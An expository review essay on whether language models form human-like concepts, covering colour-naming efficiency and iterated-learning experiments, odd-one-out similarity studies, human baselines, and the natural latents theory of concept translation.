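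The researchers used the information bottleneck to calculate the highest possible accuracy for each level of complexity. Real languages came close to this limit, with an average loss of 0.18 bits. The weight on accuracy that best fitted them averaged 1.03, just above the point at which distinctions start to be worth making.

To test whether any sensible vocabulary would come close to the limit, Zaslavsky and colleagues compared each language with 39 artificial versions that kept the pattern of its categories but shifted them all around the range of hues. Shifting every boundary by one place makes no difference to accuracy on the four-hue circle, but the real colour space is irregular, so shifting the boundaries can affect accuracy. In the real space, 93% of the languages did better than all of their shifted versions, and the rest did better than most of theirs.

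Efficient vocabularies also have soft boundaries, which fits the fact that speakers disagree about chips between green and blue. As the weight on accuracy rises, new categories appear in roughly the order that Berlin and Kay proposed in 1969 for the growth of colour vocabularies: dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. The main exception is yellow, which appears first in the calculation, although the simplest real vocabularies have no dominant yellow category.

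The calculation also requires an estimate of how often people need to talk about each colour, which the researchers derived from the naming data. When they instead assumed that people need to talk about every chip equally often, the average loss rose to 0.24 bits and the optimal categories resembled the real ones less closely. The finding that languages are near the limit therefore holds without the estimate, but the close match between the optimal and real categories partly depends on it.

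### Naming colours in English

Imel and Zaslavsky applied the same measures to 39 models from the Gemini, Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Olmo and GPT-2 families. Each model named the 330 chips one at a time, choosing from 14 English words: the eleven basic terms plus "peach", "lavender" and "maroon". The text prompts gave each colour's amounts of red, green and blue (RGB) as three numbers between 0 and 1.

Many models used simpler colour systems than English speakers do, and some of the weaker ones produced no coherent categories. Larger models and those with instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses) generally did better. Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came closest to English, though neither matched it exactly. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B matched English less closely despite its size. The instruction-tuned Olmo 2 32B divided the colour chips more like Mayoruna,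 an Amazonian language in the World Color Survey, than like English.

The researchers also tested copies of the base Olmo 2 32B model saved during training. The model's match with English improved only slightly during pre-training on up to 6 trillion tokens. The match then improved sharply within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage, which used a curated mix of texts, including instruction data. Such a fast improvement suggests the model already contained much of the relevant information about colour and mainly got better at using it to answer questions.

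When the researchers replaced the RGB values with CIELAB coordinates, the four best models did much worse. Imel and Zaslavsky see this as a key difference between how models and people represent colour, because CIELAB is closer to human perception. But the models may have done worse because the notation was unfamiliar. Web pages specify colours in RGB, so training text links many RGB values to colour names, and CIELAB values are probably much rarer. Most people couldn't name a colour from its CIELAB coordinates either.

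Some of the models can also process images. Showing them a coloured square instead of numbers helped the smaller ones but not the larger ones, which it sometimes made worse. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, gave the same 330 chips as images to six vision-language models. On 111 typical, strongly coloured chips, the models agreed with human names 83–100% of the time. On the full set, which also includes the colours in between, they agreed only 64–83% of the time with two computer models of human colour naming.

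### Passing invented words down a chain

A model that names colours as English speakers do may only be reproducing associations from its training text. To look for a more general bias, Imel and Zaslavsky used iterated learning, in which each learner's answers are used to teach the next learner.

Each learner sees names for only some of the colours and has to guess the rest, so the guesses depend partly on what kinds of category the learner tends to expect. The effect of even a weak tendency builds up over the generations. Suppose learners turn a scattered vocabulary into a compact one 30% of the time, and a compact one into a scattered one 5% of the time. If every chain starts with a scattered vocabulary, 30% of the chains have a compact one after one generation, 70% after four and 85% after thirteen.

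Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that if all the learners in a chain share the same prior expectations and update them by the rules of probability, their vocabularies eventually reflect only those expectations, whatever the starting point. Using one model for a whole chain meets the first condition, but nobody has shown that language models meet the second.

The experiment copied one by Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in which people passed on random colour vocabularies for 13 generations. Those vocabularies became more regular and came to resemble real ones. For the models, each chain worked as follows:

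1. The prompt paired a sample of colours with invented words such as "Tovo" and "Feglu". It gave six examples for each allowed word, so a six-word vocabulary came with 36. At the start, the pairings were random.
2. The model chose one of the allowed words for each of the 330 chips. The prompt also included its ten most recent answers.
3. A random sample of these answers became the examples for the next generation.

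The chains ran for up to 13 generations, with vocabularies of two to six words, or 14. The model's weights did not change, so all the learning took place within the prompt. The prompt called the RGB values "features" and never mentioned colour.

The researchers ran this test on Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. All four models' vocabularies became more like those of real languages and more efficient, coming near the theoretical limit after about four generations. Only Gemini's covered the full range of complexity found in human languages, while the other three models ended with simpler vocabularies.

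A very simple vocabulary can be efficient without being useful. A vocabulary with one word for all colours has zero complexity and zero accuracy, which puts it exactly on the efficiency limit. When Imel and Zaslavsky ran 20 chains with smaller models, 19 ended with one word. Moving towards the limit is therefore good evidence of human-like categories only if the vocabulary also keeps a useful number of distinctions.

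Gemini passed two further tests. Shifting its final categories around the range of hues made them less efficient and less like those of real languages, but the other models' results were less clear. In the 14-word chains, Gemini also did better than a simple program that gave each colour the same word as the most similar example. The other three models matched human languages less well than this program.

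The 14-word prompts contained 84 examples, and only Gemini could sometimes recall enough of them to pass a basic check. The other models may therefore have produced simple vocabularies because they had trouble using long prompts, rather than because of a bias toward simple categories. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may not hold for newer ones.

Imel and Zaslavsky argue that the models weren't merely mimicking patterns in their training data, since the words were new and the prompt didn't mention colour. But a model could still treat three numbers between 0 and 1 as an RGB value and draw on what it has learned about colour names.

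A small test with circles instead of colours makes this more plausible. The researchers used 64 circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line drawn from the centre to the edge. Gemini had trouble when the prompt described each circle by two numbers. The researchers suggest this is because online text links colour values to what people see, but probably doesn't do the same for these numbers. When they showed Gemini pictures instead, it developed increasingly compact categories based on both size and angle. These results suggest that the tendency isn't limited to colour, but also that familiarity with RGB values helped in the main experiment. The test covered one model with four allowed words and didn't measure efficiency.

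### Efficient vocabularies that no language uses

Even an efficient vocabulary may not match a human one. On the four-hue circle, one speaker could use a single word for red and yellow, and another a single word for yellow and green, with each using a second word for the remaining two hues. Their vocabularies would be equally complex and equally accurate, but they would disagree about half of the hues, however their words were paired up.

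In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023), Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier showed that the real colour space also allows many efficient vocabularies unlike those of human languages. They generated 800 artificial vocabularies of three to ten words by choosing a random colour chip as the centre of each category and naming the other chips mostly after nearby centres. All were highly efficient, and they tended to be more efficient than real languages, but 38% were clearly unlike any language in the World Color Survey.

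This is compatible with the finding that 93% of languages do better than all of their shifted versions. That test compares each language only with shifted versions of itself, so it shows that the categories suit the shape of the colour space, not that they are the best possible.

Something besides efficiency must therefore explain why human vocabularies resemble each other. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) discusses ease of learning, alongside efficient communication, as a source of the features that word meanings share across languages. Carlsson and colleagues combined the two in small neural networks. In each generation, a speaker network learned colour names from the previous speaker, then played a game in which a listener network guessed the colour it named. The final vocabularies were efficient and tended to be more like human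 ones than the random vocabularies were. Neither learning nor communication alone produced this result as clearly.

Successful communication can even make categories less human-like. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, first trained networks on English colour names and then had them play a similar game. The networks communicated well, but their categories often had gaps, which are rare in human colour categories. For example, a colour between two "greens" might not count as green. Categories had fewer gaps when a speaker had many listeners, perhaps because a private code is harder to develop with 30 partners than with one. The most human-like vocabularies emerged when networks had both many listeners and extra training on rare colour words.

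### Colour inside the models

The naming experiments measure behaviour, so they don't show whether a model arranges colours internally as people see them. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared the internal representations of colour descriptions with distances in CIELAB. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, most scores were between 0 and 0.2. For everyday and figurative descriptions, the match was best in the early layers and fell by about 80% by the last layer. At their best layers, descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", matched three to four times as well as those without one, such as "dull teal".

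Descriptions of the same colours in different languages matched each other much better than they matched CIELAB, with average scores of 0.56–0.71 at the input and 0.29–0.56 at the last layer. Some of the match at the input may reflect similar spellings across languages. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a structure that languages partly share, and that it comes more from how people write about colour than from how colours look. The models may still encode human distinctions despite their weak match with CIELAB, since a probe on one layer of Mistral 7B could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy.

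How closely networks that learn from images match human colour categories depends on their training. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared the embeddings that eleven networks produce from images with a model of human colour categories that allows partial membership, so a colour can be somewhat red and somewhat brown. The networks matched the category boundaries about equally well, but differed in how well they matched degrees of membership. The two best had learned by filling in hidden parts of images, without any words, and had correlations of about 0.67. The best of the others reached 0.58.

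The networks also differed in their training data and other details, so the training task may not be the cause. Still, words don't seem to be necessary for learning a human-like colour structure.

Models that connect images with words can also differ from people in the colours they associate with things. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, had 162 such models and 325 people match 100 words to the 480 colours of a board game. The models often agreed with people about concrete things such as foods and plants. They did worse on abstract words and popular culture, and often chose the same blue when a word had no obvious colour. Some human associations can't be learned from how a thing looks. For example, Spanish speakers mostly chose yellow for "tractor" because of a popular song.

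### Why human categories can look both efficient and inefficient

Human colour vocabularies look nearly optimal in these studies, whereas Shani and colleagues found human categories such as fruit and furniture inefficient. The results are compatible because the studies measure loss differently. The colour studies measure the difference between what the speaker has in mind and what the listener understands, in a space based on human vision. Shani and colleagues measured how widely a category's members spread out in a model's embedding space.

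Suppose a model's embeddings place the red and green of the four-hue circle close together because its training text often mentions them together in descriptions of traffic lights. Measured by the embeddings, a single word for both colours would lose almost no information, but a human listener would learn nothing from it.

Human languages can name objects efficiently too, so the contrast isn't simply between colours and objects. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues, 2019) examined Dutch and French names for 192 household containers, such as bottles and boxes. It based the containers' similarity on how 65 Dutch speakers sorted them into piles. By this human standard, both languages were near the theoretical limit, with losses of 0.16 bits for Dutch and 0.18 for French. Each did better than all 10,000 artificial versions of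 it that the researchers made by shuffling the names among the containers.

A human standard can favour human categories, just as a model's embeddings favour groups made from those embeddings. The Dutch speakers may have sorted containers partly by name, which would make the names look more efficient. This is less of a problem for colour, because CIELAB describes how colours look, not what people call them.

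The colour experiments also provide a fairer test of whether models compress more than people, because they score both in the same space. Many models kept fewer bits about colour than English speakers did, even though they could choose from 14 words, and three of the four larger models in the chain experiment settled on simple vocabularies. Gemini 2.0 did neither, so learning from text doesn't seem to make heavier compression unavoidable. In the weaker models, it may be a sign that they haven't learned the colour words well.

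## Do people and models see the same similarities between things?

CIELAB gives researchers an outside standard for how similar two colours look, but no comparable standard exists for objects, so researchers have to ask people. Many recent studies do this with the odd-one-out task, in which a participant is given three objects and decides which two are most similar, leaving the third as the odd one out. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car.

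When people choose which two of three objects are most alike, the third object affects what the other two seem to have in common. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food. They might not if the third object is wine, because milk and wine are a more specific kind of food. Choices about many triplets can therefore reveal which properties people use to compare things.

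Much of this research uses THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects. These objects can be grouped into about 1.06 billion sets of three, too many to test them all. One large dataset contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, which is about 0.44% of the number of possible sets.

### From choices to dimensions

To predict the missing answers, researchers look for a small number of properties that explain the choices they have. They give each object a weight of zero or more on each of 100 dimensions. The weights start out random, so at first the dimensions mean nothing. To find the similarity of two objects, the method multiplies their weights on each dimension and adds up the results. The predicted probability that someone pairs object A with object B is then

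e^(similarity of A and B) ÷ (the sum of e^similarity for all three pairs)

Here are some invented weights for three objects:

| Object | Animal | Food | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Spider | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Strawberry | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

The similarity is 2.25 for the ladybird and the spider, 1 for the ladybird and the strawberry, and 0 for the spider and the strawberry. The method predicts that 72% of people will pair the two animals and 21% will pair the two red things. If we delete the "red" dimension, the prediction for the two red things falls to 9%. Researchers delete dimensions in this way to find out which ones a choice depends on.

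Training adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. It also penalises the sum of the weights, as a sparse autoencoder does, so that only a few dimensions describe each object. Researchers then discard dimensions that have small weights for every object and name each remaining one by looking at the objects with the largest weights on it.

The human choices produced 66 dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists "animal-related", "metallic or artificial", "red", "tubular" and "thin or flat" among them.

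### Meaning and appearance

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two models that are now old. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short descriptions, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures, as people had. The researchers then recovered dimensions from each model's choices in the same way.

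Many of the models' dimensions matched human ones. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the number in the human set. Of these, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. The dimensions also reflected familiar categories. When the researchers assigned each object to the category whose average was closest to it, they were right for 83% of objects with GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with people's.

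The differences were mostly about appearance. People had dimensions for red, white and black that both models lacked. The models divided some categories more finely than people did. GPT-3.5, for example, had separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. Explaining nearly all of its predictable choices also took fewer dimensions per object, 3 to 8 compared with 7 to 13 for people.

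Some of this gap comes from the test, because people saw a particular apple, while a general description of an apple may not mention its colour. Du and colleagues report that language models' choices became more like people's when the text described the individual pictures. But Gemini was given the pictures and still had no dimensions for red or black, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested the internal representations of Llama 3 70B on odd-one-out choices and also found that they diverged from people on visual dimensions.

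Networks that learn only from images have the opposite bias. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the same kind of analysis to such a network and found that it gave more weight to how things look, while people gave more weight to what they are. The overall correlation between the network's similarities and people's was 0.55. The bias towards appearance was smaller in CLIP, which learns from captions as well as pictures.

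Mahner and colleagues also found that people and the network sometimes made the same choice for different reasons. For example, a person might pair a ladybird with a spider because both are animals, while a network might pair them because both are small and have thin legs. The two could disagree if the third object in the triplet were a small mechanical toy with thin legs. So a high rate of agreement on one set of triplets doesn't guarantee agreement on another.

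### The comparison with brain activity

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people who had looked at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. Because nobody had made odd-one-out choices about these photographs, the researchers trained a program to estimate each photograph's position on the 66 dimensions from features computed by CLIP.

The researchers then tested whether photographs with similar estimates also produced similar brain activity. Across the brain, the dimensions from GPT-3.5's choices matched this activity about 60% as well as the dimensions from people's choices did, and Gemini's matched it about 85% as well. When the researchers used the dimensions to predict activity at individual points in the brain, GPT-3.5's did about 90% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's did nearly as well. The match was best in regions that respond to places,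 bodies and faces.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the estimates for people, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all came from the same CLIP features, so some of their shared success at predicting brain activity may come from CLIP. The models' choices probably also contributed, since Gemini's dimensions predicted activity in those regions better than dimensions derived from CLIP alone. But the result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 or Gemini processes a photograph the way a brain does.

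### Why a correlation needs a human baseline

The 66 human dimensions predicted 64.1% of individual human choices, compared with 33.3% for guessing. No method could predict every choice, because people don't always choose the same odd one out. Du and colleagues estimated the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling, at 67.2%, so the dimensions reached about 95% of that.

In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues asked people which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and used the answers to arrange 30 items in a space by similarity. The arrangement predicted 75% of new answers, which was also how often the participants agreed with each other.

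Correlations need the same treatment. Du and colleagues split each set of choices in half, measured how well the halves agreed, and corrected for unreliable answers:

corrected correlation = raw correlation ÷ √(model's reliability × people's reliability)

Suppose a model always repeats its answers, so its reliability is 1, and its raw correlation with people is 0.6. If the two halves of the human data correlate at 0.81, the corrected correlation is 0.6 ÷ √0.81 = 0.67, and the model differs substantially from people. If the halves correlate at only 0.36, the corrected correlation is 0.6 ÷ √0.36 = 1, and the model matches people as well as such noisy data can show.

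Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, had students and language models answer 40 questions about each of 240 sentences, including idioms, sarcasm and slang. They compared average answers, then compared which sentences each group treated as similar. On similarity, GPT-4's correlations with people were between 0.60 and 0.85 when the prompt specified the form of the answer. This result is hard to interpret because the paper puts the correlation between two groups of people at 0.95–1.00 in one passage and 0.75–0.85 in another. GPT-4 clearly falls short of the higher range, but if the lower one is correct, it is about as close to people on some kinds of sentence as they are to each other.

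A baseline also depends on whether it describes groups or individuals. Suppose any two people's answers correlate at 0.3. The averages of two groups of 20 people would correlate at about 0.90, because averaging cancels out many individual differences. A person outside the group would correlate at only about 0.52 with the average of a group of 20. A model that scored 0.52 against that average would be far below the group baseline but would agree with the average about as well as an ordinary person does.

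### What comes to mind for abstract words

A picture can show a flamingo but not an abstract concept such as justice, so Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, repeated two earlier word-based studies with 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the original studies, people listed properties, situations or associations that came to mind for abstract words. For "justice", someone might list a courtroom, or anger at being cheated.

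In the first experiment, the models listed four properties for each of 293 words. Another language model sorted the answers into four groups: things people perceive or do, internal states and emotions, social matters, and verbal associations. For each group, the researchers then tested whether the words that drew many answers of that kind from people also drew many from a model.

In the first experiment, the best model had an average correlation of 0.38 with people, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. The models also gave more verbal associations than people and fewer answers about emotions and internal states. In the second experiment, which used 235 words and different groups of answers, the best models reached 0.37, compared with 0.92 between groups of people.

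Sorting the answers by hand made almost no difference to the result. The human figures are for groups, so a single person would probably also score below 0.92. But this difference between groups and individuals can't easily explain why the models leaned towards verbal associations, or why they resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

The same models did much better when the researchers asked them directly how strongly they related words to 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best average correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, compared with about 0.87 between people. For the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human baseline on ratings but only 32% on listing properties. They evidently have much of the relevant information but, unless asked for it, don't use it as people do. For example, a model could rate "eviction"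 as highly emotional and still leave out the tenants' distress when someone asks what an eviction involves.

Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that training on text encourages verbal associations. Models without post-training showed the same general pattern but were moderately closer to people, so post-training seems to contribute too.

### Do larger models come closer to people?

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people rate 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs on ten dimensions, including perception, space, emotion and causality. They gave the same task to GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The models they ranked as larger came closer to people in how the ten dimensions related to each other. These models' ratings also came closer to people's on eight of the dimensions, but there was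 no clear trend for emotion or animacy (how alive something is).

The study also recorded the brain activity of a speaker who told eight stories and of 22 people who listened to the recording. For each dimension, the researchers estimated the part of the speaker's activity that followed the ratings of the words, then tested whether it helped predict the listeners' activity. Both human and model ratings improved the predictions beyond what the sounds of speech explained. The activity that larger models' ratings explained overlapped more with the activity that human ratings explained. The models differed most from people on the dimensions of animacy, emotion and socialness.

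The evidence that size caused the improvement is limited. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so Hong and colleagues ranked them using outside estimates and treated the order as a rough guide to capability. The other four models all matched people more closely than GPT-3.5 did, so that one weak, old model may account for much of the trend.

Other studies reach different conclusions about size:

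| Study | Task | Effect of size on the match with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Rating words on ten dimensions | Better, except on emotion and animacy |
| Chlapanis and colleagues | Rating words on 14 dimensions | Better |
| Chlapanis and colleagues | Listing properties of abstract words | No reliable change |
| Bollepally and colleagues | Similarities between sentences, in three Gemma models | Little change |

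The task explains at least part of the disagreement, because Chlapanis and colleagues got both of their results with the same 21 models. A rating question names the dimension, so a model only has to apply it to the word. In a free list, the model also has to select what to mention. Larger models seem to improve more at applying a dimension than at selecting what to mention.

How closely models match people also depends on the kind of word or dimension, though studies disagree about where models are weakest. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models with people on about 4,442 concepts and found the main gap in features related to the senses and movement. Hong and colleagues found larger gaps in emotion and social meaning. A study of household objects and a study of words like "justice"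 could therefore give different answers about the same model.

Researchers also get different results when they examine internal activity instead of answers. Similarities based on the choices of Qwen2-VL, a model that processes images and text, correlated with people's at 0.70, but those based on distances between its internal features correlated at only 0.42. Du and colleagues took those features from the last layer of the part that processes images, so the comparison left out the language layers, which the model's answers could also draw on.

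In two Gemma 3 models, by contrast, internal features sometimes matched human ratings better than the models' own answers did. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings, though Chlapanis and colleagues searched many features for the best match, which makes high correlations more likely. When they amplified a feature related to social meaning, the smaller model listed more social properties, but amplifying features in this way didn't close the gap with people.

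The choice of layer can affect the match with human judgments more than the size of the model does, as it did when Shani and colleagues compared models with human category boundaries. A study of only the last layer of each model might show no effect of size because larger models represent the relevant similarities in earlier layers.

### Which people are the standard?

Every human baseline reflects the particular people tested. The 20 raters in the Mandarin study were 20 to 30 years old, and 16 were women. The students who judged "Gen Z slang" for Bollepally and colleagues were about 19 on average, and older people might well have matched their judgments less closely than GPT-4 did.

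People from similar backgrounds also disagree about common concepts. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half the participants judged animals and half judged politicians. Each question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they weren't answering at random.

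Agreement between people averaged 50% and ranged from 33% to 62% across concepts. These figures must measure something other than the simple rate of agreement, although the paper takes the average to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. The questions had only two possible answers, so two people from even an evenly divided group would agree about half the time, and a simple rate could not be as low as 33%.

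The study's other analysis gives better evidence of disagreement. Marti and colleagues grouped people with similar patterns of answers, allowing for some inconsistency in each person's answers. They found about 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two people shared a variant was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. Two variants may differ on only a few comparisons, so holding different variants doesn't mean that most people misunderstand each other when they talk about finches.

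People were largely unaware of these differences. They typically expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave. When 1,000 other people judged lists of features, nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, measured disagreement using people's own definitions. They asked 125 people from 18 countries to define nine concepts, including plant, rose, jacket and chess, in 100 to 150 characters. They then used a language model to turn each definition into an embedding and calculated

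sharedness = 1 − average dissimilarity between two people's definitions

Sharedness ranged from 0.79 for "plant" to 0.85 for "jacket". For comparison, the same calculation gives 0.67 between definitions of a rose and definitions of a jacket. In each group of three related concepts, people agreed least about the broadest one, so "plant" scored lower than "flower" or "rose".

The second measure, idiosyncrasy, is the share of the variation in these differences that comes from some people being consistently far from everyone else. It was between 65% and 73%. Each participant defined each concept only once, so an unusual definition may reflect what that person happened to write that day rather than a stable personal concept. About 81% of the participants were not native speakers of English, so some of the variation may also come from wording.

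In a further test, participants chose which of two descriptions better fitted their idea of a concept, such as an oak in a forest or an orchid in a pot for "plant". The embedding of a person's own definition predicted 63.0% of these choices, slightly more than the 60.6% predicted by the embedding of someone else's. People gave the same answer 89.3% of the time when asked the same question twice, so the definitions missed much of what guided their choices. The method also assumes that the language model's embeddings reflect how similar people find the definitions. Durstewitz and Buehler got similar results with three such models, but these could share the same biases.

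If people hold different versions of a concept, averaging their answers can create a standard that fits none of them. Suppose half of a group believes that a penguin is more like a chicken than a whale, and the other half believes the opposite just as firmly. Their average answer would be that the penguin is equally similar to both. A model that gave this answer would match the average but disagree with every person in the group. To detect this, researchers would need to keep each person's answers and test whether the model's pattern of answers resembles any one person's.

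## Must different minds arrive at the same concepts?

The concepts of current models match people's in some respects but not in others. More data and better training would remove the differences only if minds that predict the same world well must form the same concepts.

Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, considered whether every scientific theory has a rival that fits the same observations but contradicts it, and isn't just the same theory in different words. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, says Quine regarded this as an open question. Examples easily prove the weaker claim that two models can make the same predictions with quite different internal variables.

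Suppose it rains on half of all days in a northern town and half of all days in a southern town, and the two towns have the same weather on 75% of days. Alice's model first sets the northern town's weather, then gives the southern town the same weather 75% of the time. Bob's model includes a weather front that nobody observes. The front is present on half of all days, and each town independently follows it (rain with the front, dry without it) about 85% of the time. Both models give the same probability to every combination of weather in the two towns, so no record of rain there could be evidence for one model over the other, even though nothing in Alice's model corresponds to Bob's front.

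### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent can be sure its concepts will translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observables, X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent, a hidden variable that accounts for all the dependence between the two observables. Alice wants a latent that anyone could calculate from Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses.

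Two conditions matter. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent satisfies redundancy if we can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of all the molecules in two regions that are some distance apart. We can determine the temperature very precisely from either region alone, so redundancy holds. Mediation also holds, because once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the details of the other. The molecules' chaotic motion destroys any finer connection between them.

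The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. To see why, suppose Bob's latent mediates between the two regions but leaves the temperature equally likely to be 20 or 21 degrees. Someone could calculate the temperature from the first region and again from the second. Given Bob's latent, the regions are independent, so the two results would disagree half the time. But redundancy means they always agree. Two independent quantities always agree only if neither can vary, so Bob's latent must fix the temperature.

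If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of the first region, X₁, as his latent. It trivially mediates, because once we know everything about X₁, we can learn nothing more about it from X₂. For the guarantee to hold, we must therefore be able to calculate Alice's latent from X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so we must be able to calculate her latent from X₂ as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, and Alice's latent satisfies mediation by assumption, so it is natural.

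The guarantee is only that Bob's latent determines Alice's. His might contain the temperature plus the speed of one particular molecule, and Alice couldn't recover that speed from her latent. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, just as a temperature in Celsius determines the temperature in Fahrenheit and vice versa.

Natural latents also connect translation with compression. Suppose an agent has to predict X₂ from X₁ while keeping as few bits as possible. If a natural latent exists, it contains all the information in X₁ that helps predict X₂, and all the information it contains is also about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will therefore tend to represent natural latents. This is a reason to expect convergence, but they don't prove that training will find natural latents.

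### An example with a coin

The theorem also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits. For two observables, the uncertainty that remains about the redundant variable once we know the mediator is at most

mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

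The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. The more common side is nearly redundant, since both batches usually give the same answer. After seeing the second batch, Carol has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's answer. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

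Almost all of the uncertainty comes from coins within about three percentage points of fair. For most coins, the two batches are practically certain to agree.

The more common side is not itself a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. Even if we already know that heads is more common, finding 900 heads in the first batch means the second will probably contain about 900 too.

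### When the guarantee fails

The theorems allow small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that both agents assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables, X₁ and X₂. A chess program that predicts the outcomes of positions better than any person fails this condition for the positions where people might want to learn from it. The agents can disagree about other things, so they could still share concepts for the parts of the world that both predict equally well.

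They also have to divide the world in the same way. Suppose Alice divides the gas into regions, while Bob divides it into two parts, the positions of all the molecules and their velocities. In an ideal gas in a fixed container, the positions contain no information about the temperature or the velocities. Bob's two parts are therefore independent, so they give him no reason to represent temperature.

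Even with full agreement, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one requires a fact that can be read with certainty from each observable alone, and the observables must be independent given that fact. The two towns have no such fact, because every combination of rain and dry weather sometimes occurs, so nothing that varies can be read with certainty from each town alone. Alice and Bob can therefore predict the weather identically with latents that don't determine each other.

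Finally, a translation may exist but be impractical to compute. Bob's latent could be an encrypted record of every molecule in the first region. That record determines the temperature, but in practice nobody could calculate the temperature from it without the key. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

The theorems could be correct even if the world rarely met these conditions. *An Ontology of Representations*, a critical essay, accepts the mathematics but disputes Wentworth's broader claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis. This hypothesis is that the physical world has such structure and that many kinds of mind will converge on it. One of the essay's objections is that temperature has different physical bases in different materials. In an ideal gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules,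 but in solids or radiation it is something else.

This objection is not decisive, because a gas and its metal container reach the same temperature in equilibrium, so it can be measured from either one. The essay's better example is mass, which has different properties in Newton's physics and in Einstein's, and the two concepts agree closely only under some conditions. A natural latent could be approximate in the same way, so the dispute is largely about how accurate the approximations are and how widely they hold.

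### "Tree", "honest" and "harm"

Any mediator determines any redundant variable, so a useful first test of a human concept is whether it can be identified from each of several separate parts of the world. "Oak" does well if the observables are two leaves from the same plant. Each leaf has a recognisable shape and contains the plant's DNA, so either one is enough to tell whether the plant is an oak. An agent that fully explains what the leaves have in common must therefore also have enough information to tell.

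"Tree" does less well, because a hazel can grow as a shrub or a small tree, and a single leaf may not show which. The word also depends on a vague boundary of height and shape. Agents who divide the plant differently, say into its trunk and its shadow, might both find that it is a tree, but they would probably still disagree about tall shrubs.

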